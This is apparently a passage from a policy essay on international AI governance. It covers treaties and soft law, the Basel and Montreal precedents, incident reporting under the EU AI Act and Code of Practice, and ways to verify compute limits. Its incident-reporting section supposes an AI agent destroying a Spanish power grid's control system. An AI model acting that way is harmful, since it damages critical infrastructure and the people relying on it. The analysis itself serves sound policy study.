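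Supporters also see non-binding texts as a first step towards law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares twenty jurisdictions. Almost all of them cover the same four functions in similar terms and draw on the same few international texts, but they differ in nearly everything else. For example, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models their rules cover. International texts therefore seem to spread ideas more easily than legal duties.

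The main argument for binding agreements is that they are more credible. A state that breaks a treaty risks legal sanctions and damage to its reputation, so other states have more reason to believe its promise. If its parliament has turned the treaty into national law, people in that country can also go to court over a breach. A treaty can set up a tribunal to settle questions that the drafters did not foresee.

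Binding rules can also spread the burden evenly. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* makes this argument about companies that produce DNA to order, because a customer could use the DNA to build a dangerous virus. If only some countries require these companies to screen orders, the customer can buy from a company in a country that doesn't. A careful AI developer has a similar problem when a less careful rival can release its model first.

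Legal commitments can also survive a change of government, whereas the Trade and Technology Council did not. But a treaty doesn't guarantee this. The US has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and any party to the Council of Europe's AI treaty can withdraw within months.

According to Shaffer and Pollack, states tend to choose binding rules where cooperation brings large benefits and cheating would be tempting and would harm the others. By that standard, a shared method for grading AI tests hardly needs a treaty, because no country gains much by secretly using a different one. A limit on the size of models would need one much more, because a country that secretly broke it could take the lead.

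These arguments assume that states choose a legal form to solve a shared problem. Shaffer and Pollack object that powerful states also use one form to undermine the other. When the EU and the US disagreed over genetically modified foods, each promoted the international rules and forums that suited it. In such a conflict, a voluntary standard can lose its flexibility, because governments that expect it to count in a legal dispute bargain over it as hard as they would over a treaty. A binding rule can become less certain as governments adopt new declarations that conflict with it.

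AI policy shows signs that non-binding texts can both support binding law and be used against it. The EU's Code of Practice adds detail to the AI Act's general duties. But the US could cite the AI Opportunity Partnership's pro-growth language when it attacks the Act in trade talks.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Shaffer and Pollack stress the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance and effectiveness. If a treaty requires a 10 per cent cut in pollution that factory closures would have caused anyway, the country complies fully but the treaty has changed nothing. The scores for companies' White House promises measured only compliance.

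Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues examined the effects of international treaties in a 2022 article in the journal PNAS. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. About 82 of these reported enough detail for their results to be pooled statistically in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

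Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. The researchers found no significant benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report three further patterns:

- **Enforcement.** Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they provided for consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.
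- **Negotiating forum.** Treaties from economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, but those from UN agencies and human rights organisations did not. Smaller forums also seemed to do better.
- **Timing.** Effects were larger when researchers measured them at signature than when they measured them at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the attention and contact during negotiations may matter more than the legal duty that follows.

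These findings are discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It comes from a human rights organisation, has no sanctions, and relies on complaints, national oversight and state reports. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties of this kind, outside trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members differ in other ways. A government that already planned to improve may sign early, which could explain the timing result. A repressive government may sign for the diplomatic credit, which would make a harmless treaty look harmful. The synthesis links the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, for instance, but that does not prove the convention caused it. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* describes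 how such problems have led scholars to try experiments, and notes that some earlier work found benefits from human rights treaties under the right conditions.

The statistics are also hard to interpret. To combine studies of subjects as different as trade and child health, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but not how much good the treaty did. Suppose one treaty cuts deaths by an estimated 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25, and another cuts them by an estimated 10 per cent, with a standard error of 5. The first has a Z-statistic of 4 and the second only 2, although the second treaty's estimated effect is ten times as large.

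An average can also hide individual successes, and 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence. *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly gives the larger figure as the number analysed. The finding on enforcement remains useful, but governments may be more willing to accept sanctions where they already agree, so enforcement may not fully explain why treaties with sanctions succeed.

The synthesis did not compare treaties with non-binding agreements, so it cannot show which form works better. The evidence on voluntary agreements is not encouraging either. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to limit the recruitment of doctors and nurses from countries that lack them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on its effect in four high-income countries. Eleven months after the code was adopted, most of the people interviewed knew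 of no significant policy change resulting from it. The finding was much the same four years after adoption.

The same organisation's tobacco treaty has had more visible legal effects. Uruguay relied on the treaty to defend its tobacco rules before an international tribunal. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* uses this example to show how a treaty can help a government that wants to regulate. Governments adopted an additional protocol on illicit trade in 2012, but it took six years to enter into force, a period in which AI developers release several generations of models.

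### The Basel bank rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, has no power to make law, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard it agreed on in 1988. Under that standard, international banks should hold capital (money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses) worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, adjusted for risk.

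For example, a bank might have lent €100 million to companies and €100 million to home buyers. Under the 1988 rules, company loans counted in full and most mortgages at half their value, so the bank's risk-weighted assets were €150 million and it needed €12 million of capital. Regulators in any country could do the same calculation.

The rules spread largely because of market access. In 1987 the US and the UK agreed on a common approach, which put pressure on Japan and others whose banks wanted to do business in New York and London. A common minimum also reassured each government that strict rules at home would not cause its banks to lose business to foreign ones. Like the members of the Financial Stability Board, the regulators who wrote the standard could use their existing powers to make it binding at home.

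The Basel Committee now publishes grades for how closely its members follow its standards. In 2014 it judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", but it had no way to penalise the EU. The Committee's standards also failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. By then they let large banks estimate risk with their own models, and many banks turned out to have far too little capital. Frontier AI developers have similar discretion today when they set their own risk thresholds and judge their own test results.

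### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is binding and has one of the best records of any environmental treaty. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. *Lessons for COP30* reports a 98 per cent reduction in all ozone-depleting substances.

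The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and the ban later covered products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Developing countries that joined also got ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund to help with the cost.

The treaty is also easy to tighten. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the schedule for a substance the treaty already covers, and the change binds everyone without new ratification. This weakens the argument that binding rules must be slow to adapt. AI negotiators could use the same method to lower a threshold or add a test.

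Verification was easier for CFCs because they mix into the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned CFC. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, where emissions then fell.

Some of the success had little to do with the treaty's design. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest could profit from selling substitutes. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes that some analysts call ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning its members' interests were close enough for them to agree quickly.

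### How far AI resembles either case

AI also has few leading producers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice wrote in an accompanying statement that they had expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have the strictest duties. A regulator can watch so few companies closely. But once a developer releases an open model, anyone can copy it, so controlling the developer is not enough.

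Market access could work for AI as it did for banking, since few large companies would want to lose the EU's customers. Trade measures are riskier. The countries that banned trade in CFCs with outsiders included the US and had substitutes for the chemicals. If a group without the US banned American models, it would lose many of the best models available. It would have more influence over chips, because the machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands.

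AI lacks a measure as widely accepted as the capital ratio is in banking. Computing power is easy to state as a number but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and institutes can get different test scores from the same model. Violations of an AI agreement are also harder to detect than violations of the Montreal Protocol, because training a model leaves no chemical trace in the air. A company that gives up a dangerous model may also have nothing equally profitable to sell in its place.

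The Basel approach therefore looks more attainable for testing and safeguards. Governments could agree on a standard without a treaty and apply it to every company that sells in their markets. But most governments outside the EU would first have to give a regulator the power to enforce it. A limit on what companies may build would need something closer to the Montreal Protocol, with consequences for countries that don't join and a reliable way to detect cheating.

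### Reporting a serious incident

The difference between the legal forms is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose a Californian company sells a frontier model in the EU and has signed the Hiroshima code, the Paris Call and the EU's Code of Practice. On Monday 1 March 2027 it learns that an agent running on the model has probably destroyed the control system of a regional power grid in Spain, and that parts of the system are beyond repair. Assume for now that the Council of Europe's treaty is in force.

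| Text | Whom the company must tell | By when | What follows from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Nobody in particular; it "should" inform authorities "as appropriate" | No deadline | No fine; possible delisting if its OECD report is false |
| Paris Call | Nobody in particular; it has promised to take part in reporting and early warning | No deadline | Criticism |
| Council of Europe treaty | Nobody directly; the duties fall on states | No deadline for incidents | No penalty under the treaty |
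| AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Within two days, by Wednesday 3 March | Questions from the AI Office and possible action under the Act |

The G7's Hiroshima code encourages companies to keep records of incidents and work with others to fix their causes. The company could share information about the grid failure with other developers, governments, researchers or the public, but it decides what is "appropriate" and may protect its intellectual property. It could wait for its next yearly report to the OECD and describe its incident procedures there without mentioning the grid failure.

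The Paris Call is closer to what the situation requires. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands describes rapid alert systems that build on existing cybersecurity arrangements and aim to stop failures from spreading. It also mentions sharing between governments, between AI companies, and between companies and governments. But it doesn't require anyone to set up such a system by a certain date. Spain and the EU did not sign, so even a signatory government that heard of the incident first would have promised them nothing.

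Under the Council of Europe's treaty, the EU would apply the AI Act to the company. The treaty would also give people whose human rights were significantly affected a way to complain, and place a general duty on governments to exchange information, but it would set no deadline for either.

The two-day deadline comes from the Code of Practice. For these models, the AI Act itself requires only a report without undue delay, although BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the deadline to the Act. The code allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the period starts once the company reasonably suspects that the model caused the disruption.

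If the problem remained unresolved, the company would have to send an update at least every four weeks. After a first report on 3 March, the next would be due by 31 March. A final report would be due 60 days after the incident ended, which would be 9 June if engineers restored the grid on 10 April. The company would have to keep its reports for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

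A company like Meta, which refused to sign the code, would still have to report under the Act, but could dispute how much delay is "undue". The supplier of a high-risk system built on the model could have a separate duty to report to the Spanish authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* gives a deadline for such reports of 15 days in general and two days in urgent cases, although most of the high-risk rules will not yet apply in March 2027.

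If the company said nothing, Spain would still know about the power failure, since EU cybersecurity law requires grid operators to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. But it might not know that the model was involved. An employee could tell the AI Office confidentially, or investigators could find the agent's traces. The Office could then demand documents, and the Commission could fine the company for failing to report and for any misleading answer. But the Office's small staff might struggle with such an investigation. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, more than twice its recent size.

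None of these texts requires the company to tell the US government. The AI Act also doesn't require the AI Office to warn authorities in the US, the UK or Japan, where the same agent may be running. The binding reporting duties end in the EU, so any warning to other countries depends on confidentiality arrangements and goodwill. A modest agreement between regulators, with named contacts and its own two-day deadline, would close much of this gap without a treaty.

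### Designs for an international AI body

Researchers have proposed institutions that would do more than pass on warnings. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who include Snidal and Yoshua Bengio, set out four models in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*:

- a commission that builds scientific agreement on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI
- a governance organisation that sets standards, helps countries apply them and may monitor compliance
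- a partnership of governments and companies that develops frontier AI or buys access to it for countries that lack it
- a research project that gives leading safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models

Governments have since built parts of this. The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report do much of the commission's work, and the joint tests by AI safety institutes are a small version of the research project. The largest gap is the governance organisation, although Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board could fill some of it. Combining all four tasks in one body would be risky, because the partnership would spread powerful technology to more countries while the governance organisation would have to restrain its most dangerous uses.

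Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way for an international organisation to have influence without regulating companies directly. It would set minimum standards for national AI rules, check whether each country had adopted and was enforcing them, and certify those that passed. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

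A country that passed a strict law but whose regulator never inspected anyone would lose its certificate. All its AI companies, including the careful ones, would then lose customers abroad, which would give them a reason to press their government for better enforcement. The international body would not need to examine every model or see every trade secret. In civil aviation, an international organisation similarly audits how well each country oversees its airlines.

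The plan combines Basel's reliance on national regulators with the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, so it shares their weaknesses. Import bans could break trade law and would be hard to apply, because a product may contain code or designs from many AI systems. The plan would also put little pressure on the US unless most of its trading partners were willing to give up American AI. The certificates would be most useful if the US or China joined early, as the US and the UK did with the Basel banking rules.

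### Checking what a country is building

The reliability of a certificate depends on the inspection behind it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and technical methods for checking compliance. The rules could set a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would then have to account for all the specialised AI chips above that amount.

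At the rate in PPC Land's example, a secret cluster of 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the AI Act's threshold in about eight months. An agreement that limited only the size of each data centre could therefore fail to catch a party that trained a model slowly on a small hidden cluster.

Inspectors could start by visiting data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as possible with current technology and points to nuclear inspectors, who combine visits with records, cameras and satellite images. But visits require many staff and show only what is happening that day. The most demanding audits, which would look continuously for deliberate deception, are not yet feasible.

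A less intrusive check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre-optic cable. If a reply over the cable arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. If the chip had been moved 3,000 kilometres away, its reply over the cable would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because network traffic can also cause delays.

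*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying verification methods on export controls first. The US already wants to know whether the chips it allows companies to sell abroad stay where the buyer said they would. Checks that worked for this purpose could later support an international agreement, but they might also make one harder to reach if other countries came to see them as tools for American control over the chip trade.

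*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could detect forbidden research once they had located most of the world's chips, since a chip's location does not show what it is being used for. Inspectors could review large training runs for suspicious new methods and use software to scan what people ask models to do. A cheater might develop a method on a small secret cluster but then need a large, monitored one to train the full model, which would give inspectors a chance to detect the method.

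Scanning all use of AI would expose trade secrets and private conversations, so many governments and companies would probably reject it even if they supported the agreement's aim. Checking the location of chips and the size of training runs would intrude much less but leave more room to cheat, especially if better training methods kept reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.
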